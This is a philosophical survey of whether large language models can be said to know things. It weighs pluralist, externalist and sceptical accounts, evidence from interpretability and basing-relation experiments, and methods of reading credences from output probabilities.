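Instrumental knowledge has a different origin. To predict the next word well, a network has to identify the kind of text it is processing. "TL;DR" signals a summary, and a French sentence after an English one may signal a translation. Yildirim and Paul suggest that a model learns the structure of such tasks from the corpus and applies it to new prompts. They think translation may need hardly any worldly knowledge. A system could translate an English recipe into French by tracking how phrases in the two languages correspond, without representing an oven.

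They illustrated the difference by asking GPT-4 about the ball and the box ten times, and it answered correctly every time. When they asked whether it is easier to balance a sphere on a cube or a cube on a sphere, it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere in eight of ten runs. A person with a mental picture of the objects would hardly notice the change of words. The model may have been comparing how plausible the two phrases sounded, which works for common wordings and fails for rarer ones.

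This is one pair of questions put to a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about later systems. If a newer model answers both versions correctly, it may have acquired a representation of balance, or its developers may have trained it on more text about spheres and cubes. Rewording a question makes the second explanation less likely, but no list of questions can rule it out, and researchers have to look inside the network to do that.

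Yildirim and Paul treat a study of the board game Othello by Kenneth Li and colleagues as their best evidence. The researchers trained a small language model to predict legal moves, giving it only sequences of moves from randomly generated games and never a board. Yet they could tell from the model's internal activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. When they altered the activations to change a square, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. The model was therefore relying partly on an internal representation of the board to predict moves.

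Predicting text can therefore produce a world model, but Yildirim and Paul are cautious about generalizing from this finding. The Othello model had more than a million training examples for a world of 64 squares, and every square had its own token. Ordinary text covers a much larger world much more sparsely, and it doesn't have a separate token for each part of the things it describes. Yildirim and Paul also cite a study that compared how similar colour words are inside language models with how similar the colours look to people. The correlation was only about 0.2, although colours have a simple structure and people write about them constantly. Yildirim and Paul expect better models to do better, but they concede that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models build world models in general.

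They guess that models acquire worldly knowledge in degrees, depending on how much computation it takes and how useful it is. Predicting whether a spilled liquid will run left or right takes a crude simulation, while predicting its exact path takes a fine one. Most sentences about spills need only the crude simulation, so training does little to make a network build the fine one. Similarly, a model might learn from recipes that a hotter oven browns the crust sooner without learning how long the heat takes to reach the middle of an unusually deep tin.

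The kind of knowledge matters when a model cannot check its training data. Instrumental knowledge of baking temperatures might be little more than the ability to produce the right number after the right words. A model with only that ability would have no way to reject 450°F if the recipes it was trained on had wrongly given that temperature. A model with some representation of how heat travels through batter could use it to reject a wrong number, even in a recipe it has never seen. Yildirim and Paul do not claim that current models do this, and a published reply to them denies that abilities like these amount to knowledge.

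### Knowledge that no single answer reveals

Tests of ability usually look at what a model prints. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) calls what these tests measure explicit knowledge. It distinguishes this from implicit knowledge, which consists of all the questions that an algorithm with access to the model's probabilities could answer using a fixed amount of computation.

The distinction is useful for base models, which have not learned to answer questions. A base model asked how hot the oven should be may continue with a second question, as if it were writing a quiz, and so fail the test. But a short program could compare the probabilities of "350" and "450" after the words "Bake the cake at", find 0.9 and 0.1, and report the more probable one. The temperature is therefore part of the model's implicit knowledge under this definition, even if the model never states it when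 asked.

The budget in the definition prevents the algorithm from working out the answer by itself. With unlimited computing time, a program could answer a hard arithmetic question while hardly using the model. Even with a budget, it isn't always clear whether the knowledge is the model's or that of whoever knew which two probabilities to compare. Similarly, a library may contain the answer to a question, but the reader needs skill to find it.

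### Tacit knowledge

People know many things they cannot state. A native English speaker says "she bakes" and "they bake" without thinking, but may be unable to give the rule. Linguists have long described such speakers as having tacit knowledge of grammar. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies set out what a neural network would need in order to have tacit knowledge, and concluded that the usual kinds of network could not have it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge.

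Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge, because its programmers wrote "Paris is the capital of France" into a database and the program looks it up. Mere conformity requires only that a system's behaviour fit a rule, which is too easy to satisfy. In an example from Budding, a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and the rule that slit pupils mean a cat. Its behaviour on those pictures does not show which rule, if either, it uses.

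Tacit knowledge depends on how the system produces its answers. Take a network that completes sentences about landmarks. It says "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and again after "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". Davies set three conditions for saying that it tacitly knows where the tower is:

- The inputs and outputs must mean something. Sentences do.
- One internal mechanism must be a common cause of all the answers that depend on this fact.
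- The inputs about the tower must share some property that sets this mechanism going.

A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give exactly the same answers, but it would fail the condition about a common cause because it would have a hundred small mechanisms, one per sentence, and nothing that corresponded to the fact.

Davies thought neural networks don't meet the shared-property requirement. They represent a word by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Without a constant feature in the input, different mechanisms might respond on different occasions. Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models represent words and phrases with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and if similar inputs reliably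 set off the same mechanism, they do what Davies wanted the shared property to do. The reply seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle how similar the patterns must be, and it makes the argument depend mostly on the common cause.

Researchers can look for a common cause by altering parts of the network. If one mechanism produces all the answers about the tower, changing it should change all of them without affecting the answers about the Brandenburg Gate. In the memorising network, a change would affect only one sentence.

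Budding relies on a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They first disrupted a model's internal activity until it no longer completed a sentence correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which piece brought back the right answer. The search pointed to certain modules in the middle layers, which seemed to take in the name of a thing and return facts about it. The researchers then edited one of these modules so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave the new location when prompts were worded differently, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. After a similar edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model mentioned the Brandenburg Gate as a sight on the way there.

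A change that spreads to new wordings, and even to the neighbouring sights, is hard to explain if the model had stored each sentence separately. But some edits failed to spread and others damaged unrelated answers, perhaps because the same units help represent many different facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places the search had identified. If an edit can install "Rome" almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence that the model stored "Paris" in the edited module. Budding acknowledges both problems and calls the evidence preliminary. The evidence also comes from GPT-J, an early language model, though she thinks it reasonable to expect the same of later ones.

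Another difficulty is that Davies's conditions concern how a system holds a piece of information, so they can be met whether or not the information is true. The edited model's answers about Rome have a common cause, just as its answers about Paris did. The best evidence for tacit knowledge thus comes from giving a model a falsehood and finding that the model uses it as it would a fact. For grammar, the lack of a truth requirement hardly matters, because the rules that speakers follow largely make up the language, which leaves them little else to be wrong about. But the location of a tower doesn't depend on what anybody has stored. For tacit knowledge of facts to count as knowledge, the information must also be true, and there should probably be some requirement about where it came from.

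Budding does not settle whether "knowledge" is the right word here, and notes that philosophers have also disputed its use for people. A speaker can follow a grammatical rule without the concepts needed to state it, but knowing the capital of France presumably requires some idea of what a country is. Beliefs can also be used for many purposes, whereas tacit rules tend to serve only one. The edited model meets this last condition for belief fairly well, since it used the tower's new location to describe a walk through the city.

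### A word of its own

If so many of these uses of "know" need a warning, it might be better to drop the word. *The Epistemological AI Turn* (Krzanowski and Lipińska, 2026) proposes doing so and calling the structured text that language models produce "knowledgeS", with the S for "simulated".

Krzanowski and Lipińska start from the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Believing something means assenting to it, or taking it as true. Assent is a mental state, they argue, and machines have no mental states, so a language model has no beliefs and cannot know anything. They consider it a category mistake to say that a model knows something, like asking what a number weighs. They write partly for religious readers, and they also worry that people will mistake fluent machine-written text about scripture for spiritual insight. Using a word other than "knowledge" for what models have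 would remind readers that nobody vouches for the text.

The strength of the argument depends on its definition of knowledge. Krzanowski and Lipińska consider only justified true belief, but they mention that reliabilism, which requires only a reliable process, allows for knowledge in animals and machines. They also say that we speak of animals as knowing things only by analogy. Goldman would reject this, since he thought it obvious that animals have justified beliefs. Someone who agrees with Goldman therefore has no reason to see a category mistake.

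The new term is also very broad. It applies to a model's output, whereas instrumental and tacit knowledge belong to the model itself, and its definition does not require the output to be true. A well-organised paragraph recommending 450°F would count as knowledgeS as much as one recommending 350°F, so the term does not help a person decide which to follow. Krzanowski and Lipińska also ask why we are inclined to credit these systems with any kind of knowledge if they lack the human kind, and answer that "we simply do not yet know".

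### Whether pluralism answers the question

The table applies these distinctions to three models. The first learned 350°F from recipes that cooks had tested, the second learned the same figure from the misprinted cookbook and its copies, and the third learned 450°F from recipes that were wrong. The last row shows Nozick's conditions from the externalist view for comparison.

| Kind of knowledge | 350°F from tested recipes | 350°F from the misprint | 450°F from wrong recipes |
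|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worldly | If it has a suitable world model | If it has a suitable world model | No |
| Tacit, in Davies's sense | If its answers have a common cause | If its answers have a common cause | If its answers have a common cause |
| KnowledgeS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nozick's conditions | Yes | No | No |

The four pluralist rows give the same result for the tested recipes and the misprint, because these kinds of knowledge concern what a model can do, how it does it, or what it prints. None of them depends on whether the corpus was right by accident. Fierro and colleagues' definition based on intellectual virtue might distinguish the two cases, if sound ways of forming beliefs include learning from sound texts. A pluralist who grants a model instrumental or tacit knowledge has not yet addressed its inability to check its training data. That inability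 matters to the kinds of knowledge that require justification, and pluralism does not settle the disagreement between internalists and externalists about those kinds.

Pluralism does more than rename the question when its distinctions lead us to expect something we would not have expected otherwise, and the proposals differ a good deal by that standard. If a model has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is, an engineer who corrects the fact in one place should find it corrected in every wording. If its knowledge of baking is worldly, it should cope with an unfamiliar tin or oven. If that knowledge is merely instrumental, the model should do worse as questions become less like the text it learned from. Experiments can show these expectations to be wrong. KnowledgeS carries no comparable expectation and is useful for its warning instead.

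Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take the same approach to the related question of whether models understand anything. They distinguish several tiers of understanding and sort findings about the inner workings of networks by the tier each supports. They hope to replace the yes-or-no debate with a comparison between machine and human understanding. One difference is that language models tend to run several unlike mechanisms in parallel on the same problem, whereas a theory of human understanding might lead one to look for a single principle.

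Not everyone will accept dividing the question by kind of knowledge. A patient who asks whether a chatbot knows the right dose of her medicine wants to decide whether to take it. Hearing that the model knows in two senses but not in three others does not help her unless she also learns which sense matters for her decision. That sense is presumably close to reliability on questions like hers, which brings back the problem of saying which questions are like hers.

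Distinguishing senses of "know" cannot answer every objection. Millière and Buckner trace the disputes over language models to long-standing disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Krzanowski and Lipińska's premise that a machine cannot assent to anything raises one of these disagreements. A pluralist can set the premise aside by choosing a sense of "know" that doesn't require assent. But someone who thinks that every real kind of knowledge involves a mind taking something to be true will reply that what the pluralist has found in language models is interesting but isn't knowledge.

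## The view that a language model knows nothing

People who deny that language models know anything often give several reasons at once. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists seven differences between human and machine judgment, including experience, motivation and the grasp of causes. It concludes that a model's outputs, even when correct, do not come from a system that "forms beliefs, adjudicates evidence, monitors epistemic error, or bears stakes". These are separate objections. For example, a judge can weigh evidence without having a stake in the case, and having a stake does not ensure that someone weighs evidence well.

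The view rests on at least three arguments with different premises. To see how each relates to the training data, we can imagine a perfect corpus, in which every statement is true and comes from somebody who checked it. We can also imagine a model that can audit its corpus.

| Argument | Premises | With a perfect corpus | With the ability to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knower | Only agents know things. A language model is a tool, and tools are not agents. | Both premises stand | Both premises stand |
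| No reasons | Knowledge requires reasons that the knower can reflect on. A language model has no access to such reasons and repeats the errors in its corpus. | There are no errors to repeat, but the rest stands | Most of the second premise falls |
| No basing | To know something, one must believe it because of good grounds. A language model's outputs do not rest on the grounds it gives. | Both premises stand | Both premises stand |

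Only the argument about reasons depends on the model's inability to check its training data. Someone who accepts either of the other two arguments would deny that a model knows the right temperature for baking a cake even if it had checked every recipe in that data.

### Maps and abacuses

*LLMs don't know anything*, by Goddu, Noë and Thompson, replies to Yildirim and Paul's proposal that language models have instrumental knowledge. They write that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use such tools, but the knowledge stays with the makers and users. Goddu and colleagues would not call the map ignorant either, because it is a tool with no destination of its own to reach. In the case of the cake, the cooks who tested the recipes know the temperature, and so perhaps does the person who reads "350°F" on the screen. The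 model only passed the figure from the cooks to the reader.

Goddu and colleagues also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists already use for what people and other animals learn by noticing how their actions affect what happens, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Predicting the next token is a different ability. If you see coloured lights on a wall repeat in the order green, yellow, red, you can soon predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing them, or what would make them stop. Goddu and colleagues think that no amount of prediction from observations can supply the idea of *making* something happen, which children seem to develop from their own and other people's purposeful actions.

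This fits pretraining better than what comes afterwards. A model that edits a program, runs it, reads the error message and edits it again is making changes and observing their effects. If developers then adjust its parameters based on how such attempts turn out, the process looks much like what psychologists call instrumental learning.

Goddu and colleagues reply that the tasks are ours. In their view, a language model performs no task of its own, and its answers are true and relevant only by our standards. But an accountant who works entirely on other people's books still knows what is in them. To exclude the model but not the accountant, they must hold that she can know things because she has a life of her own, with needs and purposes. Their short letter relies mostly on earlier work for the claim that language models are not agents.

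Their other main reason is that a model of something does not become the thing it models. This is true of a storm, since a simulated one produces no rain, but less clearly true of arithmetic, since a program that simulates adding two numbers does add them. The analogy with maps therefore assumes that knowing is more like a storm than like addition, and people who disagree about machine minds will also disagree about that assumption.

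The best-known reply is that a language model, unlike a map, can answer new questions. If someone asks a chatbot how to bake a cake in a clay flowerpot at high altitude, it can give an answer that appears in none of its training documents. But answering new questions isn't enough to show knowledge, because a pocket calculator gives the right answer to sums that nobody has entered before, and few people would say it knows the answers.

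*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) develops a more careful version of the reply. It defines "bibliotechnism" as the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, and that their output has meaning only because the texts they learned from had meaning. New sentences are not a serious problem for this view, because even a simple program that picks each word by counting which words followed the previous few in a corpus will produce sentences nobody has written, and these can inherit their meaning from the people who wrote the originals.

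New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Suppose a model is helping to run a bakery and starts calling the oven that runs hot "Bertha". No text in the corpus used the name for that oven, so the model can't have inherited the connection. A defender of bibliotechnism can try to trace it back to human writers indirectly, but the explanation becomes complicated and predicts less than the hypothesis that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Whether this matters depends on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour well. Anyone with some confidence in that view should count such cases as evidence that models have beliefs, though Goddu and colleagues presumably have no confidence in it.

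Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations of what the system does, then use general assumptions about how mental states are related to infer what else must be true of it. If it answers a question, for example, it presumably has some view about the answer. They criticise sceptics who say that a language model is "just" this or that, and they say their argument does not presuppose functionalism, the theory that to have a mind is to have states with the right causal roles. But the argument depends mostly on the starting observations, and Goddu and colleagues would say that ChatGPT only appears to answer questions, because its makers designed it to look like someone who does.

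*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* makes a related argument that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that a language model cannot plausibly have those intentions. The paper nevertheless allows that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the output. Similarly, people can trust their lives to an accurate map while denying that it knows the way. The argument that there is no knower therefore gives no reason to doubt the answer "350°F".

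### Reasons open to reflection

The corpus does matter in Hila's argument. Hila's standard for justification is that a belief can amount to knowledge "only through backing of reasons adduced as premises". Reflective knowledge requires both a justified true belief and an awareness that one formed the belief in a reliable way.

A mathematical example shows how demanding this is. Mathematicians have proved that some infinite sets are larger than others. A student can accept the result because mathematicians vouch for the proof, or she can work through the steps and see that they follow. She has the highest kind of justification only in the second case. Hila says the same of empirical theories. Physicists accept general relativity because they have compared its predictions with observations, and they could revise or reject it if the predictions failed.

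Hila does not think language models are epistemically worthless. Following Sosa, he distinguishes reflective knowledge from animal knowledge, which a creature has when a reliable process produces its beliefs, and he grants that neural networks have something like the latter. On his account, however, they lack two things that reflective knowledge needs:

- *Access to reasons.* A model does not represent to itself why its information is well founded.
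- *Access to ground truth.* People control the samples it learns from, and it cannot evaluate evidence as a check on what it has learned.

Hila infers from this that a model's performance is only as good as its data. If developers train it on false or badly reasoned material, it will "unreflectively reproduce those errors". A cook who has been told 450°F can ask who says so and why, but on Hila's view the model can only repeat the figure.

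The rest of the argument does not depend on the prediction about errors. A model trained on a perfect corpus would have no errors to reproduce, but it would still lack the reasons, like a student who has memorised a flawless textbook. Hila says that even if engineers could explain exactly how the network arrived at its answers, the explanations would let people evaluate the model but would not give the model any justification of its own.

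Hila calls models transmitters of information that humans have already justified, which is too simple. When a model writes a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before, no human has justified the result in advance. The proof also supplies reasons as premises, as his standard requires. He could reply that the model does not understand the steps, and that the result becomes knowledge only when a person has reflected on them. His argument would then depend on what understanding is rather than on where the information came from.

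The more common objection is that most human knowledge fails the reflective standard too. Hila largely agrees. He says that people give up applying the standard to "the vast majority of their knowledge" and trust that others have applied it. Structural engineers rely on equations they have not derived, and commuters cross bridges without knowing the equations. He solves this by locating justification in the community. The engineer's standards, the commuter's trust and the institutions that connect them are justified together, provided people reason carefully in their own field and keep checking that their sources in other fields are reliable.

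This allows the commuter to have knowledge, but it changes the case against the model. If a commuter can rely on an engineer without being able to follow the engineer's reasoning, then lacking the reasons oneself does not rule out knowledge. The case against the model must instead be that it cannot tell good sources from bad ones. Hila thinks it cannot, citing the persistence of hallucinations (false but plausible outputs) and models' dependence on their training data. But this support is quite general, since people also make things up and depend on what they were taught. Researchers can test whether a model can recognise an unreliable source or an unreliable answer of its own.

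On another reading of the standard, a believer must be able to get the reasons but doesn't need to have them now. Hila seems to allow this for people. Nobody can tell by introspection how the visual system produces colours, but we can investigate it and come to represent the causes to ourselves. A model with search tools and access to papers on neural networks could investigate its own processing in a similar way. Hila says that the required self-representation "at present escapes engineering", which leaves open whether it always will.

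### Believing for a reason

A model may give the right temperature and correctly explain it by how fast the crust browns and how long the middle takes to set, yet have produced the temperature for some other reason. Philosophers say that a belief must be *based* on its grounds, and they call this connection the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. A juror who has heard conclusive evidence of guilt but convicts because she dislikes the defendant's face has a good reason for her belief, but her belief isn't based on it.

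Most accounts say that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes the belief. An example from Alvin Plantinga shows that this is not quite enough. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills his tea, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia causes this belief but is not his reason for it. Kevin McCain therefore counts only direct causes, where a reason is a direct cause if changing it and nothing else would change the belief. The reason must also be enough to keep the belief in place if we removed the other causes. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes several rivals to the causal account. On one, a belief is based on a reason if the person would be disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. On another, it depends on what the person would say if asked to defend the belief.

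For most people, these tests usually give the same result. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* argues that they give different results for language models, because a model's justification for a choice has little to do with whether the choice works. In the paper's experiments, Camilo Chacón Sartori gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, two kinds of engineering task. In one, the model tried to make small programs run faster. It saw a few hardware measurements, stated what it thought was slowing the program down, chose one of 12 changes and saw the result. In the other, it tried to improve the training of a small image classifier, with 24 possible changes and much more informative measurements. Each run had ten rounds.

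| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training an image classifier | 60% | 90% |

On one program, the model proposed a change that it said would reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor has to wait for data from slower memory. The program did get faster, by 1.3 percent at best, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In the image task, the model correctly worked out that a new training method had made learning unstable, but the remedy it chose raised the classifier's error measure from 0.77 to 1.17. Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's explanations, even when correct, do not produce its successes, so a proper basing relation is missing.

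The figures are less reliable than they look. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the explanation scores could be off by 10 to 15 points, and that two tasks can show only that such mismatches are possible. In a further test on the programs, the average share of successful changes never rose above about 33 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the 72 percent in the table. When the models reasoned at greater length, the mismatches fell from 50 to 20 percent, although the programs ran no faster.

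Even if the figures are right, the conclusion does not follow. A belief or action can be based on a reason that is false. In the nineteenth century, people drained marshes because they thought that bad air caused malaria. Malaria declined because mosquitoes had been breeding there, but people had still acted on their false explanation. Similarly, a doctor can choose a drug because of a correct diagnosis and find that it doesn't help. The mismatches in the table are evidence of luck in one task and of poor judgement in the other. Showing that the model's choice is not based on its stated reason would require changing that reason and finding that the choice stayed the same.

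*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) describes experiments closer to this. The researchers gave language models a question with different kinds of evidence and measured how their answers and confidence changed. True and relevant evidence produced high accuracy and high confidence. Conflicting evidence produced inconsistent responses. Irrelevant evidence lowered both accuracy and confidence, although by the rules of probability it should have had no effect. So the answers depended on the evidence, but partly on features of it that had no bearing on the truth. This is a flawed kind of basing, which suggests that basing comes in degrees.

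Those experiments concern evidence in the prompt. The answer "350°F" usually comes from the model's parameters, and the recipes that shaped them can no longer be removed. People are often in the same position. Sally, for example, forgot where she had read about broccoli. Some philosophers say that such a belief is still based on whatever originally caused it. By analogy, a model's answer might be based on the recipes, even if the explanation it generates is about crusts. The analogy is imperfect because philosophers usually treat reasons as mental states of the believer. Sally once had such a state, but it is doubtful that a network in pretraining ever did.

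*Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes a case in which the believer was never aware of the reason for her belief. A bar flashes subliminal messages saying that it sells hot pretzels, and the patrons come to believe it. If a patron reliably responds to such messages, we might plausibly say she knows the bar sells pretzels. If asked why she thought so, she would probably mention the smell or the sort of place it was, and she would be wrong about her own reason.

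The main reply to the argument from basing is that people also give reasons after the fact. Chacón Sartori cites a well-known 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people why they had preferred one item to another and got plausible explanations that did not match how they had chosen. If a false account of one's reasons ruled out knowledge, people would know much less than we suppose. But the reply does not show that models account for what they do as well as people. A skilled carpenter may be unable to say why she strikes the chisel where she does, and she will admit it. Chacón Sartori calls the language model an "anti-craftsman" because it always has an explanation ready, whether or not the explanation had anything to do with what it did.

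Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that a model's fluent explanations come from human writing. People reason from observations to the hypothesis that would best explain them, and they write the reasoning down. A model trained on their texts can reproduce the form of this reasoning from learned associations without performing the inference. This would explain the mention of cache misses, since programmers often blame them for slow code. But it would be a redescription fallacy to conclude from the training method alone that models never infer anything.

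It also isn't settled whether a model knows an answer when it has both a good argument and another source for it. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes that his client is innocent because the cards say so. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument for the client's innocence and recognises that it is sound, but only his faith in the cards is strong enough to keep him believing. Lehrer thought the argument could give the lawyer knowledge, while Goldman thought that a man who believes because of the cards does not know. A model that has memorised the answer to a sum and then writes out a correct derivation is in much the same position. Anyone who says the model doesn't know the answer because the derivation came too late is siding with Goldman.

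### Questions of fact

Some of the disagreement would survive any experiment. No measurement can tell us whether only agents know things, or whether knowledge requires reflection. But the externalist, the pluralist and the sceptic also rely on different assumptions about how language models work, and researchers can test several of these:

- **Do output probabilities behave like degrees of belief?** The externalist needs something in the model to count as a belief that cakes bake at 350°F. If the probabilities shift with the wording of a question or contradict one another, the sceptic has a stronger case that there is no belief to assess.
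- **Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?** Hila's argument assumes that it cannot. Simple reliabilism does not require this ability, but a model that has it can notice evidence against its own answers.
- **Does training treat scattered errors differently from consistent ones?** If it tends to filter out scattered errors, a model can be more accurate than its corpus, and Hila is wrong to say that its performance is only as good as its data. Consistent errors may be another matter.
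- **Can a trained model find a falsehood that its developers taught it?** A model that noticed a conflict between 450°F and what it had learned about heat would be doing part of an audit from inside. This would also be evidence for the pluralist's worldly knowledge.
- **How much can outside checks correct?** Goddu and colleagues would still call a model that corrected itself by experiment a tool, but they would have to say more about why it cannot learn what causes what.
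- **Does a model's answer change when someone removes the reason it gave?** If it usually does, the claim that models lack the basing relation is false for those answers. If it rarely does, the explanations are no guide to what the answers rest on, though the answers may still be reliable.

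## Whether output probabilities are degrees of belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. It runs from 0, for certainty that a proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. A proposition is what a whole sentence states, such as that cakes bake at 350°F. A language model's output probabilities are about which token comes next in a text. If a model gives "350" a probability of 0.9 after "Bake the cake at", this resembles being 90 percent sure that cakes bake at 350°F, but the 0.9 is the probability that the next token is "350".

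Suppose another model gives 0.6 to "350", 0.3 to "180" and 0.1 to "450". Recipes that list 180 are in Celsius, and 180°C is almost the same temperature as 350°F. The split between 0.6 and 0.3 reflects how many recipes use each scale, not doubt about the temperature, so it doesn't show that this model is less sure than the first.

Using the probability of a whole sentence does not solve the problem. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with every token. Keeling and Street (2024) calculate in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each have a combined probability of about 0.000014. A long, careful statement of a well-known fact can therefore have a much lower probability than a short falsehood.

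### Asking for a yes or a no

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, suggest asking the model a direct question and looking at the probability of "yes". Since any proposition can be turned into a question, the method gives a number for each one. They improve on the basic idea in two ways. A model can agree without using the word "yes", so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing. It can also respond without agreeing or disagreeing, for example by declining to answer, so they leave such responses out:

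credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

If someone asks a model whether 350°F is the right temperature for baking a cake, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "Correct" 0.20, "No" 0.15 and all other tokens a combined 0.10.

| What we count | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" alone | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| All words that affirm | 0.55 + 0.20 | 0.75 |
| "Yes" as a share of "Yes" and "No" | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.79 |
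| Affirming words as a share of affirming and denying words | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.83 |

Hofweber and colleagues recommend the last row, with the third as a practical approximation. The second row is defective because the same method would give the model a credence of 0.15 that 350°F is wrong, and the two credences would add up to only 0.90 instead of 1.

Keeling and Street reject all of these methods. They object to the last one because it ignores some tokens, such as "probably" and "unsure", that express an attitude to the proposition. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.05, "No" 0.01 and "Unsure" 0.94. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.06, or 0.83, the same as in the example above, although this model will nearly always answer that it is unsure. Including the hedges is difficult too, because "probably" expresses a degree of confidence and also has a probability of its own. Keeling and Street see no obvious way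 to combine, say, 0.70 on "Yes" and 0.12 on "probably" into one number.

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude phrases such as "I am quite sure" when they determine a model's credence. Otherwise, they could not test whether the model's expressions of certainty match its credence. This is a good reason to keep the two separate, but it does not help with the model that is nearly always unsure.

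Output probabilities can also change with the wording of a question. Keeling and Street note that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities of "yes", though they ask the same thing. Anyone who uses one wording to measure a model's degree of belief has to explain why that wording is the right one.

Some researchers instead ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. If it names David Fincher as the director in 95 of 100 runs, they infer a credence of about 0.95. But the count depends on the sampling settings. In the cake example, if we consider only "Yes", "Correct" and "No", the share of affirmative answers is 83 percent at a temperature of 1, 94 percent at 0.5 and 75 percent at 2. Another setting, top-p, limits sampling to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough for their combined probability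 to pass a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, only "Yes" and "Correct" remain, so every answer is affirmative.

Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and no top-p restriction, since this reproduces the distribution the model learned in training. They add that we still have no reason to think the resulting frequencies match a credence. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives one reason to doubt that they do. A person choosing between "yes" and "correct" is choosing words for a single thought, whereas random sampling from a model can produce inconsistent answers to the same question.

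These are mostly objections to ways of measuring credences, and people's credences are hard to measure too. A pollster who rewords a question will get different answers, but we don't conclude that the public has no opinions. Keeling and Street therefore treat the existence of credences in language models as plausible but unproven. An externalist may not need an exact credence. All four figures in the table are above one half, so the model favours 350°F on each way of counting. That may be enough for a belief if the model still favours 350°F when we change the wording.

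### What the probabilities can stand for

*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that researchers often confuse three things: how often people write something, which answer is best, and how likely an event is. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but 80 percent of the sentences about coin tosses in a corpus mention heads. The ideal probability of "heads" depends on whether the task is to predict text, give the best answer, or estimate the chance that the coin lands heads.

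| Task | What the probability stands for | Ideal value for "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a text as people would write it | The spread of texts in the corpus | 0.8 |
| Predict the toss | The single best answer | 1 |
| Estimate how likely heads is | The chance of the event | 0.6 |

Giving heads a probability of 1 is the best policy for someone who wants to predict correctly. Always predicting heads succeeds 60 percent of the time, while predicting heads in 60 percent of cases and tails in the rest succeeds only 52 percent of the time. So a model that always answers "heads" could be an ideal predictor, but we would be badly wrong to read its probability of 1 as the chance that the coin lands heads.

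The other readings can also conflict. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, probably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. This could accurately describe what people write, but it is wrong about bananas. Similarly, if a tenth of the public thought the earth was flat, a model that matched public opinion would tell one user in ten that it is flat, perhaps with complete confidence.

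The 0.9 for the cake is ambiguous in the same way. It correctly describes a corpus in which 900 of 1,000 documents give 350°F, but the credence those documents justify depends on how many of their writers tested the temperature and how many copied it.

A model that gives the same birth date for someone in every run may be less sure than it seems. If the aim is to be right as often as possible, it should always give the most likely date, whether that date has a 60 or a 99 percent chance of being correct. Wagner and Abend conclude that of the usual ways to get a probability from a model, only asking it to state one is meant to estimate the chance of an event. But a stated probability is itself sampled text, and the probabilities a model states for all the possible outcomes may not add up to 1.

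This creates a difficulty for Hofweber and colleagues' ratio, because they do not think every language model has beliefs. In their view, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant, by contrast, has made no mistake if she isn't one. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained are supposed to help predict the corpus. A false picture of the world would serve this purpose well if it predicted the text better, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs, even if it has a model of the world.

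They think that post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers, which gives the internal states a new purpose. Connecting a model to a camera might do the same, and so might pretraining it on texts that developers chose because they were true. A corpus that merely happened to be true would not be enough. They acknowledge that human raters can only reward answers that seem true to them. One could also object that people have beliefs even though natural selection favoured survival and reproduction rather than truth as such.

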